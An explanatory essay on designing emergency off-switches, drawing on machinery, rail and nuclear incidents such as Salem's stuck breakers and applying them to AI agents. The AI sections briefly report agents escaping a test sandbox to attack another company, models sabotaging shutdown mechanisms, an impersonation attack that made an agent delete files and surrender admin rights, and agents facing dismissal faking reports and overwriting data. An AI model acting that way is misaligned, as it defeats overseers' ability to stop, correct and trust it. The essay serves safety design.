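# Designing reliable off-switches for AI systems, and what each added trigger costs

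## Off-switches and the two ways they fail

An off-switch is any mechanism for stopping a running system in an emergency, whether a person or a device triggers it. Examples include the red button beside an escalator, the automatic shutdown system of a chemical plant, and a service that can cancel the passwords and digital keys of an AI program working in a company's accounts. Railways have had such mechanisms since the nineteenth century, and lawmakers now want them for AI. The European Union's AI Act requires "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" on high-risk systems, and a bill that reached the US Congress in July 2026 is called the AI Kill Switch Act. But in *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in only seven.

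An off-switch must work on the one day in many years when somebody needs it and do nothing on all the others. Designers can add sensors, network links and software so that it reacts to more kinds of danger, but each of those parts can break or stop the system for no reason, and some give an attacker a way in. Any addition therefore raises the questions of whether it helps the switch detect danger and whether stopping the system will then depend on it.

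### The parts of a stop path

The red stop button on a warehouse conveyor belt works by interrupting a current. While the belt runs, a small control current flows through a closed contact behind the button and into the coil of a relay, an electrically operated switch. The coil holds the relay's contact shut, which lets current reach the coil of a contactor, a relay large enough to carry a motor's current. The contactor's coil holds its heavy contacts shut against a spring, and the motor turns. Pressing the button opens the contact behind it, so the relay's coil loses its current and the relay opens. The contactor's coil then loses its current too, and the spring pulls the heavy contacts apart. This cuts power to the motor, and the belt coasts to a stop.

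The button, relay and contactor make up the *stop path*, the chain of parts that must all work for a stop to happen. ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops on machines, calls these the input, processing and output elements. *Introduction* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2018), a set of university slides on safety-critical systems, uses the process industry's terms: a sensor, a logic solver that determines whether to trigger a stop, and a *final element* that does the stopping. The logic solver can be a few relays, as here, or fixed electronics, or a computer program. The final element is the contactor in the conveyor's case, but it may be a valve or a brake in other systems.

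A *trigger* is an input that can set off a stop, and the plain conveyor has just one, the button. A *dependency* is anything the stop needs in order to happen. Here the button's contact has to open, the springs have to pull, and somebody has to be standing within reach. The stop doesn't depend on electricity, because if the power fails or a wire snaps, the coils go dead and the belt stops. Engineers call a design *fail-safe* when the likely faults in its stop path cause a stop rather than prevent one. Less likely faults can still prevent a stop. For example, a surge of current can weld the contactor's contacts together so that the springs can't separate them. Siemens' circuit example *Emergency stop with monitored start in Category 4 according to EN 954-1* (2005) has the button open two contactors, and checks the contacts before it allows a restart.

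A *heartbeat* is a repeated signal that a system needs in order to keep running. If the belt should run only while the warehouse's control computer is working, the computer can send a pulse every second to a timer in the control circuit. The timer opens the circuit and stops the belt when a pulse fails to arrive. A *bypass* is the deliberate disabling of a trigger or a whole stop path, temporarily or permanently. For example, a fitter who has to run the belt while the button's cable is unplugged might join two terminals with a wire. If the fitter forgets to remove the wire afterwards, the button looks normal but pressing it does nothing.

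### Failure on demand and spurious stop

Engineers call an event that requires a stop a *demand*. A *failure on demand* occurs when the system does not stop in response to one, and a *spurious stop* occurs when the system stops although there is no danger. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, treat these as the two main ways a safety system fails.

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. His shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without anyone pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died ten days later. The escalator needed to stop from the moment he fell, so it makes sense to count this as a failure on demand, even though the wiring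 was not at fault. It also makes sense to count the people who are supposed to press the button as part of the stop path.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, classes spurious stops as safe failures, while OREDA, a reliability database from the offshore industry, classes them as critical because they interrupt production. For an off-switch, "critical" seems more accurate. Lundteigen and Rausand (2008), in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, list lost production, stress on components, and hazards during restart. Sometimes the false activation is itself the accident, as when an airbag goes off in a moving car. False alarms also make people trust the system less, which probably matters most in the long run. Operators who no longer believe a trigger have a motive to bypass it, which leaves it unable to stop the system when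 the danger is real.

Spurious stops can come from a broken part or from parts that are working correctly. A flame detector may mistake reflected sunlight for a fire, or it may correctly detect a welder's flame. Repairing the detector will not prevent stops caused by the welder's flame.

Making one kind of failure less likely often makes the other more likely. Lundteigen and Rausand show this with a pipeline that has two shutdown valves in series, either of which can stop the flow. A dangerous flow continues only if both valves fail to close, which is much less likely than one valve failing, as long as no single cause disables both. But either valve can also close for no reason, so the pipeline has about twice as many false closures as it would with one valve. The pair of contactors on a conveyor behaves the same way.

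Human triggers involve the same trade-off. Washington's transit authority did not publicise its escalator stop buttons at first because officials feared pranksters. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Boston ran a publicity campaign after the death at Davis station, and when the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, somebody used the stop within about two minutes. One incident is weak evidence that the campaign worked, and news of the earlier death may also have made riders more aware of the button. A stop that anyone can reach is also open to misuse. The English train operator Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay.

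Making a system less likely to miss a needed stop often makes it more likely to stop needlessly, but not always. A seized actuator keeps a valve from closing and never makes one close early, so freeing it reduces missed stops without adding needless ones. Voting, a rule on how many triggers must agree before the system stops, can also help. If two of three sensors must agree, a single faulty sensor can neither block a stop nor cause one. This requires buying and maintaining more parts.

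### The rule for machines

For ordinary machinery, ISO's rules favour stopping. A single human action must start the emergency stop. The function must be available at all times and override all other functions in every operating mode, but it must not impair other protective functions, such as the release of trapped people or fire suppression. The designer must also ensure that the decision to press the button "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects." On the conveyor, this rules out a confirmation prompt, a supervisor's key, or any mode in which the button does not work. The stop then holds until a person resets it by hand, and the reset must not start the machine.

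A rule like that makes unnecessary stops more likely. They are acceptable because ISO also requires the stop to end hazardous movement "without creating additional hazards", so the designer has to work out the effects of stopping in advance and the person at the button doesn't have to. Shrouds and careful placement prevent accidental presses. The standard exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, and it forbids using the button as a substitute for guards and other safeguards.

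The rule works poorly for systems that cannot stop abruptly without harm. In a chemical plant, the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, and a sudden halt may release them. Perez notes that the law leaves emergency shutdown in such plants to trained operators who follow a written sequence.

### Tripwires and dead man's switches

A button works only if a person notices something and presses it. Automatic triggers don't depend on a person noticing, and they differ in what they do when they receive no signal. A *tripwire* does nothing until it detects something, like a thermostat that cuts the conveyor's circuit when the motor overheats. A *dead man's switch* acts unless it keeps receiving confirmation that all is well, like a pedal that the operator must hold down for the belt to move. The heartbeat from the control computer works the same way, with a machine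 in the operator's place.

Railways had a version of this in their rule books. Crews used to clip small explosive charges to the rails behind a stalled train, and a driver who ran over one had to stop and then proceed with caution. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, a driver who received no further signal had to treat its absence as a danger signal.

A tripwire covers only the dangers its designer thought of, and a broken sensor can look the same as a working one that has detected nothing. Even when a tripwire detects a danger, people may not respond correctly. In 2014, high-pressure alarms sounded in the control room of DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas. The operators attributed them to condensate in the vent pipes, a familiar problem, but the cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical whose release killed four workers.

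The main advantage of a dead man's switch is that its designers don't need to list the dangers in advance. Its weakness is that the confirmation can continue when something is wrong. In 2003, a train crashed at Waterfall, south of Sydney, after the driver died of a heart attack at the controls and his slumped body kept the pedal down. Many railways now require drivers to release the pedal and press it again at intervals. Some boats have a cord that should cut the engine if the operator falls overboard, but owners defeat it by tying it to the boat for convenience. A dead man's switch also stops the system when the confirmation lapses for a harmless reason, such as an operator shifting a foot or a computer restarting. Dead man's switches therefore tend towards spurious stops, while tripwires tend towards failure on demand.

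How a designer connects a trigger can matter as much as which trigger it is. An electrician can wire the thermostat's contact in series with the button's, so that either one breaks the circuit. If the thermostat sticks shut, it won't detect overheating, but the button still works, and the worst that adding the thermostat can do is stop the belt needlessly. Alternatively, the warehouse can fit a small computer that reads the button and the same thermostat and controls the contactor. The computer can also compare readings, warn the staff before it stops anything, and monitor ten motors at once. But the button now depends on the computer's program, and if the program hangs, pressing the button doesn't stop the belt.

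### What AI adds

The conveyor has one motor and one place to cut its power. An *agent*, meaning an AI system that acts through tools, accounts or machines rather than only producing text, may have no single place where it can be shut off. The model can run in one company's data centre while the program that carries out its instructions runs in another's, and tasks it has already scheduled wait somewhere else. Perez writes that the developer, the deployer and the infrastructure operator can each stop part of such a system, but none of them can stop all of it.

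An incident in July 2026 illustrates this. During an internal test of cyber capabilities, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and broke out to the open internet. Of these, 700 compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and blocked it on its own systems, but did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

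A model by itself only emits text, and a conventional program has to turn that text into an action. People can halt the program, whatever the model produces, by revoking its credentials, closing its account or severing its connection. The services that provide the credentials, account and connection are the final elements of an agent's stop path.

Perez had two language models from different laboratories code some 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, and in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 he kept, nothing stopped the system. This is not a failure rate, because a collection of harms leaves out the stops that came in time. The study is more useful for showing what was missing where a stop would have been possible: mostly the legal authority to intervene for deepfakes, fraud and similar harms, and mostly the technical means for physical harms and agents.

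Unlike a train, an AI system may also act on its own off-switch. In controlled tests, some AI models have sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, though nobody knows how common this is in ordinary use. Agents can also fail in the opposite way, by stopping when they shouldn't. In one such spurious stop, an attacker changed his display name to match the owner's and got an agent to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrator's privileges.

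An AI agent with administrator rights over the computers that run its off-switch can bypass the switch, either on purpose or as a side effect of another task. The switch then depends on the system it is meant to stop. A conveyor doesn't have this problem, because its motor cannot rewire its own off-switch.

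## Deciding what stopping must achieve

A level conveyor belt is easy to stop because it is harmless without power and stays that way. For most other systems, the designer has to define a *safe state* before choosing any buttons or sensors. The safe state is the condition that a stop must bring the system to, and keep it in, for the danger to be over. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt "in a safe state", but Perez points out that the Act doesn't specify what counts as one. A general law could hardly do so, because the safe state is different for a saw, a reactor and a trading program.

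To specify a safe state, the designer works out what must stop and how fast, in what order the parts shut down, and what must keep running. The designer also needs to know what will keep the system in that state when no one is attending it.

### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, has three stop categories, which differ in what happens to the power.

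A category 0 stop removes power immediately and lets the machine come to rest by itself. This suits the conveyor, which has little momentum.

A category 1 stop uses power to bring the machine to a controlled halt, then cuts the power. This suits a large circular saw, because its heavy blade would spin for a long time if the power went off, and the motor can brake it much sooner.

A category 2 stop also brings the machine to a controlled halt but leaves the power on. This suits a robot arm that pauses while a worker loads the next part, because the motors hold the arm in position and it can resume from there. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* lists all three stop categories for the company's arms.

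According to sensor maker wenglor's glossary entry *Stop Category*, categories 0 and 1 are acceptable in an emergency but category 2 is not. This is probably because a motor that still has power can start moving again if its controller fails.

A category 1 stop needs the saw's motor drive to work during the braking, and a faulty drive may be the reason for the stop. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* is therefore too simple when it assigns emergency stops to category 1 because they have to be quick. A timer that cuts the power after a fixed delay limits how long a failed drive can delay the stop. Suppose the blade coasts for 60 seconds without power, the motor can brake it in 5, and the timer cuts the power after 6. Category 1 then stops the blade 55 seconds sooner than category 0 if the drive works, and up to 6 seconds later if it has failed. That is a good trade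 for the saw, but it would be pointless for the conveyor.

### When cutting the power isn't enough

In some chemical reactors, two liquids combine and give off heat. A pump circulates cooling water and a stirrer keeps the mixture even. Cutting all the power stops the supply of fresh chemicals, but it also stops the cooling and stirring. The liquids already in the vessel keep reacting. The heat speeds up the reaction, which produces more heat, and the vessel may burst.

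An ordered shutdown closes the feed valves first and keeps the pump and stirrer running until the mixture has cooled. For several hours, the safe state therefore includes a running pump, so the stop must leave the pump's power on. Each step can also fail, so an ordered shutdown has more dependencies than a power cut. Perez describes how plants back up the ordered shutdown with relief valves and physical containment. The pressure in the vessel is enough to open a spring-loaded relief valve.

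Under US law, a court that halts a dangerous workplace operation must let the people needed for an orderly shutdown stay to carry it out.

### The train at Lac-Mégantic

On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer working alone parked a freight train on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, about seven miles above the town of Lac-Mégantic. The train's 72 tank cars held 7.7 million litres of crude oil. As the Transportation Safety Board of Canada recounts in *Runaway and main-track derailment* (2014), he set hand brakes on the five locomotives and two other cars. He then shut down four locomotives and left the lead one running, which kept up the pressure in the air brakes.

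The hand brakes should have been strong enough to hold the train on their own. Progressive Railroading's *TSB finds 18 factors caused Lac-Megantic derailment* (2014) explains that railway rules required a test of this, but that the engineer left the locomotives' air brakes on during the test. It therefore couldn't reveal that the hand brakes were too weak.

Shortly before midnight, the lead locomotive caught fire. Firefighters cut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, following the railway's instructions. This put the fire out, but with no locomotive running, air slowly leaked from the brakes. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, the train began to roll about 59 minutes after the shutdown. It reached 65 miles per hour and derailed in the centre of town, where fire and explosions killed 47 people.

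The firefighters made the locomotive safe from the fire, but the train still needed working brakes, which depended on the engine. Anything that has to hold a system unattended should keep working when the power goes off, as a properly set hand brake does, and when people follow the procedures for other emergencies.

The locomotives separated from the tank cars and came to rest on an upward slope in the eastern part of town. About an hour and a half later, during the evacuation, some of them rolled back towards the centre. Railway officials then retightened the hand brakes.

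Perez notes that regulators responded with rules on securing a stopped train. Transport Canada, for example, banned railways from leaving a locomotive unattended on a main track while it was attached to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods.

### Robots that fall over

A humanoid robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints, so cutting its power makes it fall. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that the fall of a 150-pound robot may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. An alternative is a category 1 stop, in which the robot steadies itself and crouches before its motors lose power.

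A legged robot needs space to lower itself to the ground when it is stopped. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* advises users of its robot to allow about a metre on flat ground and more on slopes. The battery, sensors and balancing software must also keep working until the robot is down, although a fault in one of them may be why somebody pressed the stop button.

A fixed crouching manoeuvre may also fail if the robot is in mid-stride. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) proposes a learned stopping manoeuvre and a learned estimate of whether it will succeed from the robot's current position. If success looks unlikely, the robot switches to damping, in which its joints resist movement and slow its collapse. This could make falls rarer, but it makes stopping depend on trained models, which can be wrong. It seems prudent to keep a plain power cut as well, in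 case the robot does not respond to the stop command.

A 2025 proposal posted by BSI, the British standards body, said that these machines were already in use at industrial facilities, although no ISO safety standard covered them. The planned standard, ISO 25785-1, is for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, and it won't apply to robots in homes. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation, which is an early stage. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) gives a start date of July 2025 and a three-year timeline, so publication may come around mid-2028. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* mentions a parallel American technical report, ANSI/A3 TR R15.108.

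### Stopping in the wrong place

When a passenger pulls the alarm between stations on London's Central Line, the train continues to the next station, and the driver can talk to the passengers in that carriage over an intercom. The alarm applies the brakes only if at least part of the train is at a platform. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a London Underground train at Holland Park station* (2014) explains the principle that a station is the best place to deal with an emergency. Passengers who climbed out in a tunnel could touch a rail carrying 630 volts. For a train with smoke on board, the safe state is therefore at a platform with the doors open, and stopping in a tunnel may only delay reaching it.

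On 25 August 2013, smoke from a faulty motor entered a train as it was leaving Holland Park station, and a passenger pulled the alarm. The train had moved about five metres, so the brakes came on and the front carriage stopped partly in the tunnel. The doors stayed locked because the rules required the driver to investigate first and make sure no doors opened in the tunnel. Passengers shouted over the intercom that there was a fire, but the driver thought they meant a fight and left his cab to look.

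After about 100 seconds, a passenger climbed out between two carriages. Around 13 people, including children, had escaped this way by the time the driver opened the doors, nearly four minutes after the train stopped. There was no fire, and nobody reported an injury.

The alarm worked as its designers intended. But they had counted a train with any part at a platform as being in a station, while under the rules on doors the same train was partly in a tunnel. The train stopped where passengers couldn't promptly leave it.

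The investigators recommended a review of the alarm equipment that drivers use on that type of train. London Underground carried out the review and proposed no further action, according to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Recommendation(s) Status*. In May 2023, on a different line, smoke entered a train leaving Clapham Common, and an alarm stopped it with two carriages in the tunnel and four at the platform. *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (Rail Accident Investigation Branch, 2024) reports that about 100 of the roughly 500 passengers got themselves out. Staff began opening the doors after about four and a half minutes, according to Railway Gazette.

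### What a stopped agent leaves behind

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to order stock, update the stock database and set prices. The agent starts ordering far too much, so an employee ends its process (the running program). That may stop the agent, but much of what it started remains in effect.

If the agent scheduled a price change for midnight, a separate program will carry it out even if the agent has stopped. Perez notes that a clean stop has to close each scheduled task and each instruction already sent.

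An agent stopped partway through an update may have recorded a delivery in one database table but not in another. A database can group such changes into a transaction, so that either all take effect or none do. But a transaction in the shop's database can't undo a change in a supplier's system. Perez also writes that many deployed agents lack such safeguards.

The designer has to decide which unfinished operations to complete and which to abandon. Aviation regulators faced a similar choice in March 2019, when the US grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes. The order took effect immediately but let aircraft already in the air complete their "soonest planned landing". For the shop, it probably makes sense to let a payment finish but interrupt a mass deletion.

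Stopping the agent doesn't cancel the orders it has already sent, so somebody has to contact the suppliers. Perez makes the same point about an agent that sells off an investment portfolio, since reversing completed trades is slow, costly and incomplete. The shop could hold each order for ten minutes before sending it. A stop would then block the most recent orders, but every legitimate order would go out ten minutes late.

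**Running copies.** The employee ended one process, but the agent may have started others. Many companies also run software that automatically restarts any program that crashes, and it may treat the stop as a crash.

**Services that people rely on.** If the shop's checkout asks the agent whether an item is in stock, stopping the agent may stop sales. Perez imagines a much worse case, in which an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Stopping the agent doesn't restart the plants, which take days to regain their capacity.

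A stop can also affect more people than intended. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

**Logs.** The employee needs a record of what the agent did in order to find the scheduled jobs and cancel the orders. Ending the process can destroy anything it held only in memory. The logs should be stored where the agent can't change them. In one experiment Perez describes, financial agents facing dismissal faked profit reports and overwrote the raw data to hide what they had done.

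### Pausing, revoking access and deleting

Pausing freezes a process but keeps its memory, so it preserves evidence and is easy to reverse. But pausing affects only the copies that somebody has found, and scheduled jobs still run. A paused process may also keep part of the database locked, which blocks other programs.

Revoking access cancels the keys and passwords that the agent uses to act. It works on every copy that uses those credentials, including copies nobody knows about, but the processes keep running. Perez distinguishes a hard stop, which revokes the system's identity and authorisations, from a soft stop, which cuts its permissions or its access to tools. A soft stop could prevent the shop's agent from ordering while letting it answer questions about stock. That would keep the checkout working, but a soft stop makes sense only if people still trust the agent's answers.

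Revocation may not be immediate, because some services accept a key until it expires without checking whether anyone has cancelled it. Suppose an agent places four orders a minute. It could place 240 more orders if its key has an hour left, or 20 if the key has five minutes left. Short-lived keys make the stop faster, but the agent then depends on the service that renews them, and an outage there causes a spurious stop.

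Deleting an agent removes one copy and any evidence it held. It doesn't cancel orders or stop other copies, and it may be impossible to reverse. This makes deletion a poor emergency measure, although it may be appropriate later if the model itself is dangerous. For the shop, the best approach is probably to revoke access and pause every known copy at the same time, then save the logs, investigate, and only then decide whether to delete anything.

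### A specification to fill in

A designer can use the questions below for any system. The answers are illustrative and describe the shop's agent.

| Question | Example answer |
|---|---|
| What danger must the stop end? | Unwanted orders and price changes |
| What must cease? | Ordering, paying and price-setting by every copy, and all jobs the agent has scheduled |
| How fast? | No new orders more than five minutes after the stop |
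| In what order? | Revoke keys and pause known copies together, then cancel scheduled jobs, then save logs |
| What happens to unfinished work? | Payments finish; database changes roll back |
| What must keep running? | The checkout, using the last confirmed stock count |
| What holds the safe state? | Cancelled keys and disabled automatic restarts, until an authorised person approves a restart |
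| What must people clean up? | Orders already with suppliers; the buyer on duty phones each one |
| What evidence must survive? | Logs and the memory of paused copies, stored where the agent can't write |
| What if the ordered stop fails? | The hosting company suspends the shop's whole account, including the checkout |
| How will staff know it worked? | The old keys fail when tested, and suppliers confirm that no new orders are arriving |

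## Building a stop path whose own faults cause a stop

After defining the safe state, the designer has to build a stop path that can still reach that state when parts of the path have broken. On machinery, the usual method is *de-energize-to-trip*, where "trip" means an emergency stop. An electric current keeps the machine running, and the machine stops when that current is lost.

The conveyor belt stops if a wire snaps, a terminal comes loose or a coil burns out, so the designer doesn't have to predict which fault will happen first. But each of these faults causes a spurious stop, and a terminal that shakes loose twice a week will tempt somebody to bypass the circuit.

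### The automatic railway brake

Trains have used the same principle since the 1870s, with air in place of current. In George Westinghouse's first air brake, the driver sent compressed air down a pipe to push the brakes on. If a hose burst or the train broke in two, the air escaped and the brakes didn't work. In his later automatic brake, air pressure in the pipe keeps the brakes off, and every carriage has its own tank of compressed air. When that pressure falls, a valve on each carriage lets air from the tank into the brake cylinder, which applies the brakes. The driver brakes by letting air out of the pipe, and a burst hose has the same effect.

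On 12 June 1889, a Sunday school excursion train stalled on a hill near Armagh, in Ireland. Its main brakes worked only while the carriages were connected to the engine. The crew uncoupled the rear carriages so that the engine could take the front ones ahead. The hand brake couldn't hold the rear carriages, which rolled back into the following train, and 80 people died. Later that year, Parliament made automatic brakes compulsory on passenger trains.

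An automatic air brake still needs the air in each carriage's tank. That air leaks away over time, so a parked train also needs hand brakes. (The locomotives at Lac-Mégantic were relying on a separate brake of the older kind.) Many heavy trucks have a parking brake in which air pressure holds back a strong spring, so a leak applies the brake.

De-energize-to-trip also fails if pressure or current remains after the stop is triggered. If someone closes a valve partway along a train's brake pipe, the carriages behind it stay pressurised and don't brake when the driver lets air out at the front. On the conveyor, a crushed cable can press a live wire against the one that feeds the relay, which then stays closed even when someone presses the button. Safety relays, which are built for stop circuits, can guard against this with two separate input circuits, because stray current would have to reach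 both to prevent a stop.

### When a stop should need power

In the reverse arrangement, *energize-to-trip*, the stop happens only if power arrives. This makes sense when a false activation would be dangerous. For example, some gases that smother a fire in a machine room can also suffocate the people in it, so a snapped wire shouldn't release the gas. It also makes sense as a second way of stopping, alongside one that works by losing power.

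In an energize-to-trip circuit, a cut wire or flat battery disables the stop, and nobody notices until they need it, so the circuit needs supervision. A monitor can pass a small current through the wiring and the coil, too weak to trip anything, and raise an alarm if it stops flowing. The circuit also needs a backup battery with a low-charge alarm. The designer should decide in advance whether the system may keep running while the stop is disabled. The small current shows only that the circuit is complete, so somebody has to operate the mechanism to check that it still moves.

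### Contacts, relays and resets

An emergency stop button's contact may stay closed for years, and its surfaces can weld together. A spring alone might not break even a light weld, so the button pushes the contact open through a rigid part, which lets the force of the hand break the weld. If the contact block falls off the back of the button, however, pressing the button no longer opens the contact. Some manufacturers add another contact that opens if the block comes loose.

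A relay's contacts can also weld shut, and nobody pushes them open by hand. In a safety relay, a rigid link joins the main contacts to a small checking contact, so that the checking contact can't close while a main contact is stuck shut. The start circuit runs through the checking contact, so the machine won't restart if a main contact has welded. With two such relays in series, the working one still stops the machine, and staff know from the failed restart that the other needs replacing. But the check happens only when the machine stops and starts again. If a conveyor runs for months without stopping, the second relay may also fail before anyone discovers that the first has.

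The stop also has to last after the fault ends, because a broken wire may touch again a second later, or the power may return while somebody is clearing a jam. To keep the belt from restarting by itself, the designer can feed the relay's coil through one of the relay's own contacts. That contact opens when the relay drops out, so restoring the current elsewhere in the circuit has no effect until a person resets the relay.

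Another precaution is to keep the stop path separate from the ordinary controls, so that a hung program can't disable the button. The button's circuit should act on the contactor directly and send the program only a copy of the signal.

All these measures help the signal reach the final element, but the final element can stick. Idaho National Laboratory reports that circuit breakers at US nuclear plants failed to open or close 102 times in 119,027 attempts between 2006 and 2020, or about 1 in 1,200. Some of those were failures to close, which wouldn't prevent a stop. A second breaker in series should make a failure to stop much rarer, but both breakers can stick at once, as they did twice in four days at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey.

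### The breakers at Salem

Electromagnetic latches hold the control rods above the core of the Salem 1 reactor. When the latches lose power, the rods fall into the core and halt the chain reaction. The current for the latches passed through two large circuit breakers in series, so opening either one would shut the reactor down.

*Salem Restart Evaluation* (Dircks, 1983), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes two devices that could open each breaker. The *undervoltage device* was an electromagnet that held back a spring. When the automatic protection system detected danger, it cut the magnet's current, and the spring was supposed to release the breaker. The *shunt coil* was an electromagnet that normally carried no current and released the breaker when current was supplied. The automatic signal went only to the undervoltage device, while the manual switch in the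 control room operated both.

The undervoltage device was the safer choice in principle, because a cut wire would trip it. But its magnet carries current for long periods, and limiting the resulting heat makes it hard to design one with much force. The shunt coil can push harder because it needs only a short burst of current. The undervoltage device therefore had less force to spare if its mechanism became stiff.

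A breaker of the same type had already failed a test at the H. B. Robinson plant in December 1973 because of friction in its undervoltage device. Westinghouse, the manufacturer, recommended regular cleaning and light lubrication, at first every six months. Its 1974 letter is attached to the NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983), which also lists single-breaker failures at Connecticut Yankee, Prairie Island and St. Lucie. The NRC also had reports of undervoltage devices failing on General Electric breakers at several plants.

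Salem had done no preventive maintenance on its breakers since installing them. One breaker on the plant's second reactor, Salem 2, failed a test in August 1982. On 6 January 1983, during a real shutdown of that reactor, one breaker stuck and the other opened. The plant then had the undervoltage devices on Salem 1's breakers cleaned, lubricated and readjusted with a Westinghouse representative present. Westinghouse later said that its technician's report mentioned only one breaker. The plant's official equipment list omitted the breakers, and staff wrongly classed the work as unrelated to safety, so nobody from quality assurance reviewed it. On 20 February, both of Salem 1's breakers worked.

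### Two failures in four days

On 22 February, Salem 1 was starting up at 20 per cent power when it lost part of its electrical supply. The water level fell in the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. The shift supervisor ordered a manual trip, but the switch handle came off in the operator's hand, and the operator had to refit it. Meanwhile, the automatic system sent a valid trip signal, but neither breaker opened. The manual trip worked about 3 seconds after that signal, according to the NRC's later analysis of both events, *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*.

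Nobody noticed that the automatic trip had failed. The operators had tripped the reactor by hand, and the plant's investigation concentrated on why they had done so. The alarm panel was designed to keep showing what first caused a trip, but the operators cleared it without noting what it showed. Three days later the reactor was starting up again.

On 25 February, at 12 per cent power, the water level fell again and both breakers failed to open on a second valid signal. This time the operators checked their instruments first, and about 25 seconds passed before they tripped the reactor by hand. Dircks reports that they took about half an hour to realise that the protection system had failed. In interviews, operators couldn't say whether a red light on the status panel meant that the system had signalled a trip or that a breaker had opened. Plant staff didn't find the earlier failure until 26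 February, when they re-examined the computer printout after questions from the NRC.

The manual trips worked because they also sent current to the shunt coils. This second route made the first failure easy to miss, because when one switch operates two devices, a successful stop doesn't show that both work. A plant can therefore keep running after losing one of its two means of stopping, unless somebody tests each separately or checks the records after every stop.

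Neither event damaged the reactor, but for each February event the NRC estimated the chance that such a failure would lead to core damage at about 1 in 430. This estimate is probably too high, at least for 25 February, because the model did not account for the reactor's low power. For the January event on the second reactor, in which one breaker did open, the NRC's *LER No. 311/83-001 and 311/82-072* gives about 1 in 2,300.

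### Why both breakers stuck

In both events, the latch in the undervoltage devices jammed, even though the wiring had worked as intended and cut the current so that the spring could push. A de-energize-to-trip design protects against faults that interrupt the power supply, but it can't free a jammed mechanism.

The exact cause of the binding is less certain. Dircks blames wear, which poor maintenance and a lack of lubrication had accelerated, and lists dirt, nicked surfaces and overly frequent operation as contributors. Westinghouse found no fault in the devices' design or manufacture. NRC consultants noticed rough latch surfaces on the original devices, and Westinghouse had started smoothing latch surfaces by hand in 1973. The plant had lubricated the failed devices soon after the second event, which removed much of the evidence, and investigators couldn't reproduce the failure.

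There is also some disagreement about how often breakers should operate. The NRC's analysis of the January failure attributes it to infrequent operation, which had let dirt build up. Both explanations could be right for different breakers, but they make it hard to choose a test interval. When the plant proposed weekly tests of the shunt coils after the accident, NRC staff objected that the tests would cause extra wear.

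The second breaker gave little protection because it was the same model as the first and had been neglected in the same way. This was a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several redundant parts at once. In the NRC's model, one breaker had a 0.15 per cent chance of failing, but once it had failed, the other had a 19 per cent chance of failing too. Two servers running the same program to revoke an agent's keys would be similarly weak, since one bug could disable both. Using a separate system to block the agent's network connection would be more like adding a shunt coil, because it would stop the agent by a different mechanism.

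### Wiring in the shunt coil

In July 1983, the NRC told plants in *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* that the automatic signal had to operate the shunt coil as well. (ATWS stands for "anticipated transient without scram", a foreseeable disturbance in which the reactor fails to shut down.) It also called for better maintenance and a review after every unplanned shutdown. The NRC's *Issue 75* also lists a requirement to test the two devices independently.

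New wiring made sense even if bad maintenance was to blame, because the January work at Salem showed that maintenance alone gave little assurance, at least when staff did it badly. The breakers failed within weeks of that work, and only two days after working correctly. A second device also covers causes of sticking that nobody has thought of. According to the NRC's *Electrical Systems Minutes* (1983), J. Ebersole argued at a meeting in June 1983 that the staff should look for common-cause failures in all of a reactor's safety systems, not only in the one that had just failed.

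The shunt coil was a good addition because either device could open the breaker. If the shunt coil's power supply fails, the undervoltage device can still open the breaker, so the stop as a whole doesn't depend on that supply. The main drawback is another source of spurious stops, since a stray current in the shunt circuit can now shut down the reactor.

Later experience suggests that the changes worked. In a supplement to its letter, *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1992), the NRC reviewed reports from 1986 to early 1991. It found several cases in which one of the two devices had failed to perform properly while the other was sound, but only one breaker that failed to open because both devices had failed. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Supplement 1 to Generic Letter 83-28* (1992), which used data up to early 1992, reports two such breakers.

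One committee member, Harold Lewis, found the small number of failures impressive but thought its meaning unclear, because nobody knew the condition of the breakers in the field. He suggested taking apart a random sample and looking for faults. That seems sensible for any device that is almost always on standby, because a low count of reported failures can also mean that few people have looked.

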